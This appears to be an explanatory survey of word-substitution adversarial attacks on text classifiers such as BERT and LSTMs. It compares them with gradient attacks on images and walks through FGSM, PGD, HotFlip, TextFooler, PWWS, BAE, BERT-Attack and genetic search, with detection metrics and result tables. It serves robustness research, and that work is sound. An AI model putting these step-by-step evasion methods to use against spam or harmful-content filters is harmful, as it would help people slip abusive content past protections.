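# Word-Substitution Attacks on Text Classifiers and How They Are Detected, Compared with Attacks on Images

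## What is an adversarial text?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or favourable and unfavourable reviews. An adversarial text is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier assigns it the wrong class, while a person would still assign it the original class. Researchers call any such input, whether text, image or sound, an adversarial example, and they call the model under attack the victim classifier. Much of the research on text concerns word-substitution attacks, in which the attacker replaces whole words, usually with near-synonyms, until the prediction changes.

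### From words to a label

A neural network computes with numbers, so text must be converted into numbers before the network can classify it. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words in some systems and fragments of words in others, and looks up each token in a fixed vocabulary. Each vocabulary entry has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it in the model. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. The network combines the embeddings into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The prediction is the class with the highest probability.

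In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) built a small pipeline of this kind for film reviews. Its vocabulary held 10,000 frequent words and one token for everything else, and it represented each word as 128 numbers. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes words in order and carries a memory from each to the next, produced an output for every word. The model averaged these outputs and used softmax to compute the probabilities of "negative" and "positive".

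*That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) shows how an attack changes a classifier's logits for one review, which begins "This is absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen" and later calls something a "sick joke". The original logits are 3.44 for negative and −3.46 for positive, which softmax converts to a 99.9% probability of negative. The attack replaced "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly". This changed the logits to −1.85 for negative and 2.17 for positive, a 98.2% probability of positive. "Tough trash" is clumsy English, but readers would still recognize the review as negative.

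Some altered texts read more smoothly. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) attacked a sentence about characters in "impossibly contrived situations" who are "totally estranged from reality". Replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" flipped the classifier's label.

### What counts as close

Let f(x) be the class that the classifier assigns to a text x, which is assumed to be correct. An altered text x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and x′ is close to x, though "close" is hard to define.

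The size of a change to an image can be measured exactly. An image x is a list of pixel values, so a change r is also a list of numbers, with a length ‖r‖. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the shortest r that makes a classifier f assign x + r to a chosen wrong class while every pixel stays within its valid range. A tiny change in the pixels does not normally change what a picture shows, so a short r is good evidence that a person would still give the image its original label.

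Text has no such measure. Counting the changed words doesn't work, because replacing "good" with "bad" changes only one word but reverses the meaning. Jin and colleagues therefore require Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε, where Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1 and ε is the lowest score they accept. They compute the score by turning each text into a vector with a second neural network and comparing the two vectors. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) instead sets an upper limit on distance, G(x, x′) ≤ ε, and describes G as a proxy.

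It stands in for human judgement, which has several parts. Jin and colleagues want people to assign the original label, find the meaning unchanged, and find the text natural and grammatical. "Tough trash" meets the first requirement but does badly on the other two. Whether a substitution is acceptable also depends on the task. Replacing "kid" with "girl" doesn't change the sentiment of a review, but Jin and colleagues point out that it can invalidate an example in textual entailment, where a system decides whether one sentence follows from another. A sentence about a running kid implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is.

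Adversarial text also cannot be held to the standard used for images, that the change be invisible. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) note in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* that every change to a text, even to a single letter, is perceptible, and that this leaves some doubt about what should count as an adversarial example.

### Letters, words and sentences

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) sorts attacks by whether they change characters, words or sentences. At the lowest level, an attack changes characters to create a typo. Pruthi and colleagues flipped the label of a favourable film review by writing "beuatiful" for "beautiful". They tested such edits on BERT, a language model from 2018 that researchers adapt to many classification tasks. One well-chosen character edit per sentence cut its accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8% on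 a two-class task, where guessing would score about 50%. Typos work because a misspelled word is usually missing from the tokenizer's vocabulary. A word-based model then receives only a catch-all token, and a model that works with word fragments receives an unfamiliar sequence of them, so both lose the informative word.

Because "beuatiful" is in no dictionary, a spell checker can also flag it and restore the word before the text reaches the classifier. But the best free spell corrector that Pruthi and colleagues found still got 11.2% of words wrong on a mixture of typos. They trained a network to infer each intended word from its first and last letters, the unordered letters in between and the neighbouring words. The network got 6.9% wrong, and using it brought BERT's accuracy under attack back up to 75%.

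A spell checker cannot detect a word substitution, because words like "tough" and "silly" are spelled correctly. If the new word is also the right part of speech, a grammar checker is unlikely to flag it either. Mosca and colleagues therefore treat spelling and syntax checks as effective against typos but not against word changes that keep the language correct.

Sentence-level attacks paraphrase the text or add a sentence that should not change the answer (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*). Researchers disagree about which level deserves the most attention. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, regard word-level attacks as the main practical threat, because spell checkers filter out typos and rewritten sentences rarely succeed or preserve the original meaning. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) instead studies character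 edits, on the grounds that word changes too easily change the meaning.

### What the attacker knows and wants

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how much each output would change if an input number changed slightly. An attacker with black-box access, such as an outsider using a commercial service, can only submit texts and see the model's output, which is either probabilities or only a label. Papernot and colleagues used white-box access, while Jin and colleagues used black-box access.

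*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes a gray-box case between white-box and black-box attacks. The attacker knows what kind of model it is but not its parameters, so they train a substitute on similar data and attack that. This can work because an adversarial image made for one network often causes errors in another, as Szegedy and colleagues found. Biggio and Roli also argue that even a black-box attacker knows something about the model. For example, anyone who attacks a spam filter knows that its makers trained it on spam.

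Attacks can also be targeted or untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the classifier output one particular wrong class. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, altered a set of unrelated pictures until a network labelled them all as ostriches. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class counts as a success. The two are the same for a classifier whose only classes are "positive" and "negative", which is one reason the distinction matters less in work on reviews than in work on images.

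### Datasets, victims and measures

Most experiments draw on a handful of public datasets. The average lengths below come from Jin and colleagues.

| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Full film reviews | Positive, negative | 215 words |
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Positive, negative | One sentence |
| Rotten Tomatoes (also MR) | Sentences from film reviews | Positive, negative | 20 words |
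| Yelp | Reviews of restaurants and other businesses | Positive, negative | 152 words |
| AG News | Titles and summaries of news articles | World, sports, business, science and technology | 43 words |

Attacks usually target LSTMs and the BERT family of models. BERT is trained on large amounts of text to predict hidden words. Researchers then fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on labelled examples of one task. The common version has 110 million parameters. DistilBERT is a smaller model derived from BERT that needs less computation, and RoBERTa is a variant with a revised training procedure. All of these models are much smaller than current large language models, but they are still the standard models for testing attacks. For example, Zhu and colleagues ran every attack in their 2026 paper against BERT.

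The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack can alter so that the classifier gets them wrong. In their best case, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, reduced a model's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, a success rate of 92%. An older attack reduced the same model's accuracy to 27.6%, a success rate of 64%. But a success rate means little without a measure of how much the attack changed the texts, and the new attack changed almost twice as many words as the older one.

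Detectors, programs that try to identify altered texts, need other measures, based on counts of right and wrong answers. A spam filter can illustrate these counts. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT to separate spam from legitimate text messages and tested it on 558 messages.

| | Filter's label: spam | Filter's label: legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
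| Actually spam | 66 | 5 | 71 |
| Actually legitimate | 2 | 485 | 487 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that were spam, here 66 of 68, or 97.1%. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of spam that the filter flagged, here 66 of 71, or 93.0%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 95.0%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that the filter flagged, here 2 of 487, or 0.4%. The same measures apply to a detector of attacks, with altered texts in place of spam and unaltered texts in place of legitimate messages.

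Many detectors give each text a score, and users choose the threshold above which it counts as altered. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen altered text scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Zhu and colleagues also report recall at a fixed false positive rate of 10%.

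A detector's precision and F1 depend on how common attacks are in the test set. Mosca and colleagues, for example, tested on sets in which half the texts were altered. On such a set, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate has 90% precision. If only 10 texts in 1,000 are altered, the same detector flags 9 of them along with 99 unaltered texts, and its precision drops to about 8%.

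### From images to text

The term "adversarial example" comes from work on images by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described such inputs as the result of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Biggio and Roli dispute dating the field from this point. Researchers had already shown in 2004 and 2005 that a few careful changes to an email could get it past a spam filter and leave it readable. Attacks on text therefore came before these attacks on images, though the spam filters were simple linear models rather than deep networks.

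Papernot and colleagues brought the two lines of research together in 2016, when they adapted a gradient method from images to their LSTM. Changing about 9 words in reviews that averaged 71 made the network misclassify all 2,000 reviews in its training set. The altered reviews read badly. "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", and they left grammar to future work. They also faced a problem that image researchers had not. An attacker can adjust a pixel to almost any value, but the set of legitimate word embeddings is finite, and most points between two words don't correspond to any word.

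## Why can image attacks not be applied directly to words?

The standard attacks on images use a gradient to change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. They work because pixel values can change by small amounts, whereas a word can only be kept or replaced with a different word.

### How a gradient attack changes an image

A loss function J(x, y) measures how badly a classifier does on an input x with the correct label y. The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters. An attacker with white-box access leaves the parameters alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

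x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of each rate, +1 or −1, so the attack moves each value up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. Attackers set ε, the perturbation budget, low enough that people don't notice the change.

Such small moves matter because their effects add up. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier's score for one class is a weighted sum of these values, the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.001, and the other class has a fixed score of 0. The attacker moves each value by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score. Each move adds only about 0.00003 on average, but together they add 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 4.7, which is enough to raise the first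 class's probability from 9% to 91%.

Goodfellow and colleagues write this shift as ε·m·n, where m is the mean absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. The shift grows with n, even though no single value changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less, because its effects mostly cancel out. If every weight in the example had a size of 0.001, random changes of 8/255 would typically shift the score by about 0.012, nearly 400 times less.

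*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) calculates how far each value must move to reverse the sign of the score without changing its size. The distance is twice the size of the score, divided by the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, that sum is about 150.5, so moving each value by 0.031, which is again 8/255, changes a score of −2.36 to +2.36.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to hold, because designers favour components that are easy to train. FGSM changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave a photograph, using ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) lists linearity among the most widely accepted explanations, but cites experiments in which linear classifiers were not always vulnerable. A rival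 explanation is that classifiers learn patterns that predict the class but are easily disrupted by small changes. FGSM needs only a usable gradient, whichever explanation is right.

The gradient of a deep network changes as the input moves, so one large step can go wrong. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵗ, y)))

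Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value that is more than ε from its original back to that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were very close together. They conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will find inputs with much higher loss.

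Hummel and colleagues compared FGSM and PGD on a network that read handwritten digits with 98.6% accuracy. At ε = 0.15, FGSM cut its accuracy to 60.2%, while 20 steps of PGD cut it to 32.5%. At ε = 0.02, accuracy stayed above 97% under both methods.

### Measuring the size of a change

A norm measures the length of a list of numbers, here the list of changes to the input. Work on images mainly uses three norms, which *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) describes as different approximations of the difference that people perceive. The table applies them to the image above.

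| Norm | What it measures | All 150,528 values moved by 8/255 | One value moved from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of values changed | 150,528 | 1 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 12.2 | 1 |
| L∞ | Largest change to any value | 0.031 | 1 |

FGSM and PGD, as given here, limit L∞. Their changes are tiny by that norm and as large as possible by L0.

L2 and L∞ mean little for words because the number a tokenizer gives each word is arbitrary. Word 512 is no closer in meaning to word 513 than to word 9,000. L0 can still be used to count the words changed, but it does not measure how much the meaning changes, as the swap of "good" for "bad" showed.

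L0 is also a poor guide to the effect on the classifier. In *PerturbScore*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) changed five words in a news item about Apple recalling laptop batteries, in two ways. Swaps made by TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, such as "recall" to "reminds" and "Product" to "Commodities", changed BERT's label from science and technology (100% confidence) to business (81%). Five random swaps, such as "said" to "rewarded", left the label unchanged, with 90% confidence. Automatic similarity scores were also nearly the same for the two versions, at 0.889 and 0.880 on one measure and 0.951 and 0.947 on another.

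Li and colleagues propose instead to measure a word change by the length of the smallest step in embedding space that shifts the classifier's output by the same amount. This puts word changes on a continuous scale, but it measures the change in the classifier's output rather than in what a reader understands.

### Steps that end between words

An attacker can compute a gradient for the embeddings and take an FGSM step from each word's vector, but the result almost never matches another word's vector. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) uses such steps to train classifiers and improves their accuracy on ordinary text. It does not present the method as a defence, because an outside attacker can submit only text and the altered vectors do not correspond to any words.

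An attacker can round each altered vector to the nearest word, but this restores the original word if the step was shorter than half the distance to the closest other word. If that distance is 1, for example, any step below 0.5 has no effect. PGD takes many small steps, and rounding after each one would undo them all.

A longer step reaches another word, but that word may not be suitable. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" often have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts. Researchers who want synonyms therefore often use "counter-fitted" embeddings, which are adjusted to move synonyms closer together and opposites further apart.

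In an example from *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (2019), rounding turned "the bears sniffed" into "a bears sniffed". The classifier, which judged whether sentences were acceptable English, changed its prediction from acceptable to unacceptable. The new sentence is ungrammatical, so the new prediction was correct and the attack had not produced an adversarial example.

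Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, tried to avoid the problem by restricting the direction of each step. They combine only directions that lead from the current word to existing words, usually its ten nearest neighbours. The weights on these directions show which replacement the step moves towards, and they can read the result as text. *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) still rounds to the closest token and reports that this keeps the text highly similar to the original sentence. Both methods still have to turn a continuous step into a choice among separate words.

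### Two permitted sets

An attacker may replace an image with any image within distance ε of it, so the allowed images form a ball around the original. For text, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) defines a substitution set S(x, i) for each position i in a text x, which contains the original word and its allowed replacements. The attacker may use any text that takes one word from each set.

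| | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for each position i | xᵢ − ε ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + ε | x′ᵢ is in S(x, i) |
| Shape | Continuous ball (under L∞, a box) | Separate points |
| Halfway between two permitted inputs | Another permitted image | Usually no text at all |
| What keeps the change acceptable | A small ε | The choice of substitutes |

If each word in a 20-word text has ten substitutes, there are 11 options per position, counting the original word, and 11²⁰ ≈ 6.7 × 10²⁰ versions of the text. Limiting the number of changes makes this set much smaller. Three positions can be chosen in 1,140 ways and filled in 1,000 ways, which gives 1,140,000 texts with exactly three changes. A classifier that processes 1,000 texts per second would need 19 minutes for these and about 21 billion years for the full set. Longer texts can have far more versions. Jia and colleagues count a median of 10³¹ permitted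 versions for IMDb reviews and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

The obstacle to a gradient attack is the distance between neighbouring words, rather than the size of the set. A stored image has only 256 levels per value, so its ball is finite too. With ε = 8/255, each value has up to 17 permitted levels, and the image in the earlier example has up to 17¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ (about 10¹⁸⁵²¹⁷) permitted versions. PGD still works because the levels are so close together that it can treat them as continuous and follow the gradient from one to the next. Neighbouring words are much further apart, so the attacker has to jump beyond the region where the gradient describes the loss.

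Finiteness also has an advantage, because a program can try every permitted version of a text if the text is short and the substitution sets are small. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, did this for sentences from SST. They took synonyms from a database of paraphrases and required the same part of speech, which left few options. The sentence with the most versions had 49 when one word could change, 674 with up to two changes and 5,136 with up to three.

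Checking every allowed version of a sentence shows definitively whether any of them changes the classifier's answer, which a failed attack does not. A gradient-guided attack with up to three changes lowered an ordinary word-based classifier's accuracy from 84.8% to 71.3%. When Huang and colleagues checked every version, accuracy fell to 69.8%. For example, the attack missed a change to a favourable sentence about the kind of film that Hollywood "too rarely provides". The classifier called the sentence negative when "provides" was replaced with "gives".

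The gap was much wider for typos, which allowed up to 1.4 million versions of a sentence. A character-based classifier scored 36.5% under the attack but 10.3% under the full check. Huang and colleagues could not extend the full check to four typos or six word changes per sentence. When there are too many versions to check, a guarantee requires a mathematical proof that covers them all at once, known as certified robustness.

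### Estimating the effect of a swap

When there are too many versions to try, an attacker needs a way to pick promising ones, because arbitrary edits may achieve little. Hummel and colleagues applied a fixed series of edits to a few spam messages, such as replacing "network" with "netw0rk" and adding a polite closing phrase, and none of the messages got past their filter. They conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on the type of data, but the comparison is uneven because only their image attacks used gradients.

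HotFlip, an attack that Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, designed mainly for characters, uses the gradient to rank swaps. It represents each symbol as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at the symbol's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Replacing symbol a with symbol b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the loss is therefore

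∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

where both derivatives refer to the position of the swap. For words, this equals the gradient at the word's embedding multiplied by the difference between the two embeddings. Suppose "good" is (1.0, 0.4), "decent" is (0.6, 0.9) and the gradient is (−0.5, 0.2). The difference is (−0.4, 0.5), so the estimated rise in the loss is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

One forward and one backward pass through the network provide the derivatives for every possible swap. For a 20-word text and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, this replaces almost 200,000 separate queries. The derivatives give only a first-order estimate of each swap's effect, which assumes that the loss keeps changing at its initial rate all the way to the new word. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each swap and keeps several promising sequences of swaps as candidates.

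By changing up to 10% of the characters, HotFlip fooled a character-based news classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues required the wrong prediction to have 90% confidence. For a word-based classifier, they required replacement words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they excluded common function words. With one or two swaps, the attack then worked on only 41 sentences, or 2% of those the model had classified correctly. Huang and colleagues' figures imply a success rate of about 16% for HotFlip with up to three changes. The models also differed, but the gap suggests how much a success rate depends on which changes are permitted.

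HotFlip also tests whether steps between words are a good substitute for real swaps. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained one classifier on inputs with altered character embeddings and another on actual character swaps. The attack's success rate was 98% against a classifier with neither kind of training, 87% after training on altered embeddings and 69% after training on swaps.

Recent models show a similar pattern. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked rerankers, which order search results by relevance. HotFlip needed an average of 62 edits against the reranker without adversarial training, 76 after PGD training on embeddings and 178 after training on HotFlip swaps. Part of the advantage of HotFlip training comes from testing with the same kind of swap. When a language model proposed the swaps instead, the averages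 were 88, 91 and 111. Against those swaps, however, PGD training protected retrievers, which find the candidate passages, slightly better than HotFlip training did.

### Optimizing a distribution over words

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) makes gradual changes possible by optimizing probabilities instead of words. The attack gives each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary, with nearly all the probability initially on the original token. It feeds the classifier an average of the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, so a position that is 70% "good" and 30% "decent" receives 0.7 times the embedding of "good" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "decent". The probabilities can change by small amounts, and the gradient indicates whether moving probability from "good" to "decent" would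 help the attack.

Such an average is again a point between words. Guo and colleagues reduce the mismatch with the Gumbel-softmax, a formula that adds random noise to the scores behind the probabilities and divides the results by a "temperature". At a low temperature, almost all the weight in each random draw falls on one token, so the classifier's input is close to real text. After 100 rounds of optimization, the attack draws up to 100 actual texts from the probabilities and stops at the first one the classifier mislabels.

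The attack also adds two penalties to its objective, one for text that is improbable under a language model and one for text whose embeddings differ too much from the original's. It cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDb. But the penalties only discourage changes of meaning and don't prevent them. In one successful example, a forecast about the number of "personal computers" became one about "personal consumers", and the classifier's label changed from science to business. Readers would probably not keep the original label for that text.

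Converting the tokens back to text also causes a smaller problem. The attack might choose the tokens "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the tokenizer then splits that word into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, and Guo and colleagues measured accuracy after splitting the text again. The method can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them, and it needs a lot of computation because a text of 43 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 require 1.29 million adjustable numbers.

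*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reduces that number by giving each position a short list of candidate replacements. One set of variables selects the positions to change, and another selects the replacements. These variables are 0 or 1 in a finished text, but the attack lets them take any value in between, adjusts them with PGD and then samples a text from them.

TextGrad succeeded against BERT on 93.5% of SST-2 sentences and took 3.7 seconds per sentence, compared with 85.7% and 11.4 seconds for the attack by Guo and colleagues. It also produced the most fluent texts, as measured by a language model. However, attacks could also succeed without gradients. Three of the four gradient-free attacks in the comparison slightly outperformed Guo and colleagues' method, and TextFooler reached 82.8% in about one second per sentence. Hou and colleagues described such attacks, which choose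 substitutes by querying the classifier, as the mainstream way to test text classifiers.

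## How does an attack find the substitutions that change a prediction?

An attacker who cannot compute gradients has to query the classifier to find out which words and replacements affect its prediction. Most such attacks rank the words of a text by their influence on the prediction. They then replace the words one at a time, choosing the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct class. The attacks differ mainly in where they get the replacements and which ones they reject.

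### The parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a software library that builds every attack from four parts. In the paper's opening example, a BERT classifier classified "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. The TextFooler attack replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", and the classifier then classified the sentence as negative with 100% confidence.

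| Part | What it settles | TextFooler's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which outputs count as success | Any label except the correct one |
| Transformation | Which replacements the attack proposes | Words with similar counter-fitted embeddings |
| Constraints | Which altered texts the attack rejects | A different part of speech, or too little similarity to the original |
| Search | Which replacements the attack tries, and in what order | The most influential words first |

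The goal, the transformation and the constraints define which texts count as successes. The search affects only whether the attack finds one of them and how many queries it makes.

Many published attacks share components. Of the 16 that Morris and colleagues rebuilt, eight use the same search method, which ranks the words once and then tries substitutions in that order.

### Synonyms from a dictionary

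Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) takes its replacements from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, rank the words by two quantities. One is saliency, the fall in the probability of the correct class y when the attack masks word wᵢ:

Sᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with wᵢ masked)

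The other is the largest fall that any synonym of wᵢ can produce:

ΔPᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with wᵢ replaced by its most damaging synonym)

The score of a word is the product of the two, after a softmax has turned the saliencies into weights that add up to 1:

Hᵢ = ΔPᵢ · exp(Sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)

Suppose a classifier gives the sentence "a warm and funny film" a 0.95 probability of being positive. The numbers in this example are invented. The words "a" and "and" have a saliency of 0 and no synonyms.

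| Word | P(positive) if masked | Saliency | Weight | Best synonym | P(positive) after swap | Drop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.196 | tender | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.029 |
| funny | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.264 | laughable | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.092 |
| film | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.186 | flick | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.047 |

In the first step, the attack replaces "funny" with "laughable". The probability falls to 0.60, so the label is still positive. In the second step, it replaces "film" with "flick". Suppose this lowers the probability to 0.42, which makes the label negative. The attack then stops with "a warm and laughable flick". If the words were ranked by saliency alone, "warm" would come second, but "film" has a synonym that lowers the probability more.

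PWWS is limited because it measures each drop in the original sentence, and the effect of a swap can change once other words have changed. If the drops simply added up, the second swap would have lowered the probability to 0.35.

The drops usually decide the order because they can vary much more than the saliency weights. Each saliency is the same starting value minus a probability between 0 and 1, so no two saliencies in a text differ by more than 1. The largest weight is therefore at most e, or about 2.7, times the smallest.

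PWWS also tries replacing the name of a person, place or organization with the most frequent name of the same type that does not occur in texts of the correct class. The version in TextAttack omits this step because it requires the full dataset and its labels.

Ren and colleagues tested how much the order matters by also replacing words from left to right, using the same synonyms. On IMDB, this lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network (CNN, a model that scans short runs of words) to 10.0%, while PWWS lowered it to 5.5%. The attacks differed more in the share of words they changed, which was 15.1% for the left-to-right attack and 3.8% for PWWS.

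### Neighbours in embedding space

TextFooler measures the importance of a word by deleting it. If F_Y(X) is the classifier's score for the correct label Y, the importance of word w is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

If deleting a word changes the label, Jin and colleagues also add the increase in the new label's score, which moves the word up the ranking. They skip common function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would damage the grammar.

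For each remaining word, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. It collects up to 50 words whose counter-fitted embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.
2. It drops candidates with a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and drops those that make the text as a whole too dissimilar, according to a second neural network.
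4. If any candidates change the label, it picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the score of the correct label most and goes on to the next word.

The third step filters out poor synonyms. In "like a south of the border melrose place", the attack replaced "place" with "spot" when it used the filter and with "mise" when it didn't. Removing the filter also made the attack stronger, lowering BERT's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes to 6.2% instead of 11.5%.

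### Words that a language model proposes

An embedding gives a word the same neighbours in every sentence, whichever meaning is intended. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example of "The restaurant service was poor", where a synonym list might offer "broke" for "poor". Its attack masks the word and has BERT fill the gap using the rest of the sentence, as BERT was originally trained to do.

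The words BERT proposes fit the grammar and context but may change the meaning. In "the food was good", BERT may propose "bad" for "good". BAE therefore drops candidates with a different part of speech from the original word and requires a similarity of at least 0.8 between the original and altered sentences. It can also insert new words next to important ones.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word visible when BERT proposes substitutes. The proposals then tend to stay closer to that word, whereas a model that sees "I like the cat" with "cat" hidden may just as well propose "dog". Leaving the words visible also allows one pass through BERT to provide candidates for every position, while BAE needs a new pass for each masked word. For sentiment tasks, BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove opposites.

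BERT splits some words into several fragments. For these words, BERT-Attack combines the proposals for each fragment and keeps the combinations that are most plausible under the language model. When the attack skipped such words instead, BERT's accuracy under attack on Yelp rose from 5.1% to 7.1%.

### Breeding altered texts

The attacks above build up one altered text. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) instead keeps a population of 60 altered texts and improves them with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection.

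Every member of the first generation is the original text with one word changed. To make a change, the attack picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours. It finds the eight nearest words in counter-fitted embeddings, keeps the four that a language model scores highest in that context, and inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong class.

The attack then draws pairs of parents, choosing texts with a higher probability of the wrong class more often. It creates a child by taking each word at random from one of the two parents, then makes one more change. The best text of each generation is kept unchanged. The attack stops when a text changes the predicted label or after 20 generations.

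Breeding can combine changes that work well together, even if they arose in different texts. But it requires many queries. Comparing four candidates for each of 60 texts over 20 generations takes 4,800 queries.

In one of the resulting texts, "terrible acting, terrible plot" became "horrific acting, horrific plot", and three other words were also replaced. The classifier's prediction changed from negative (78.0% confidence) to positive (59.8% confidence).

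### Results on film reviews

The table shows results on IMDB from papers published between 2018 and 2020. Alzantot and colleagues tested only reviews that the LSTM had classified correctly, so its accuracy before the attack is 100%.

| Attack | Victim | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | LSTM | 100% | 3% | 14.7% | – |
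| PWWS | Bidirectional LSTM | 84.9% | 2.0% | 3.4% | – |
| TextFooler | LSTM | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 666 |
| TextFooler | BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| Genetic search, run by Li, Ma and colleagues | BERT | – | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| BAE, replacements only | BERT | 85.0% | 46.0% | – | – |
| BAE, replacements and insertions | BERT | 85.0% | 16.0% | – | – |

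Every attack did severe damage, but the table does not rank them reliably, partly because their constraints differ. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that BAE with replacements alone was weaker against BERT than TextFooler, which left BERT at 32.0% accuracy in their own test. They suggest that a BERT classifier is hard to fool with words from BERT because the two models share parameters. Yet BERT-Attack also takes its words from BERT, and it did better than TextFooler. A simpler explanation is that BAE rejects more candidates than BERT-Attack, which does not check parts of speech and, in the version Morris and colleagues built, accepts a sentence similarity as low as 0.2.

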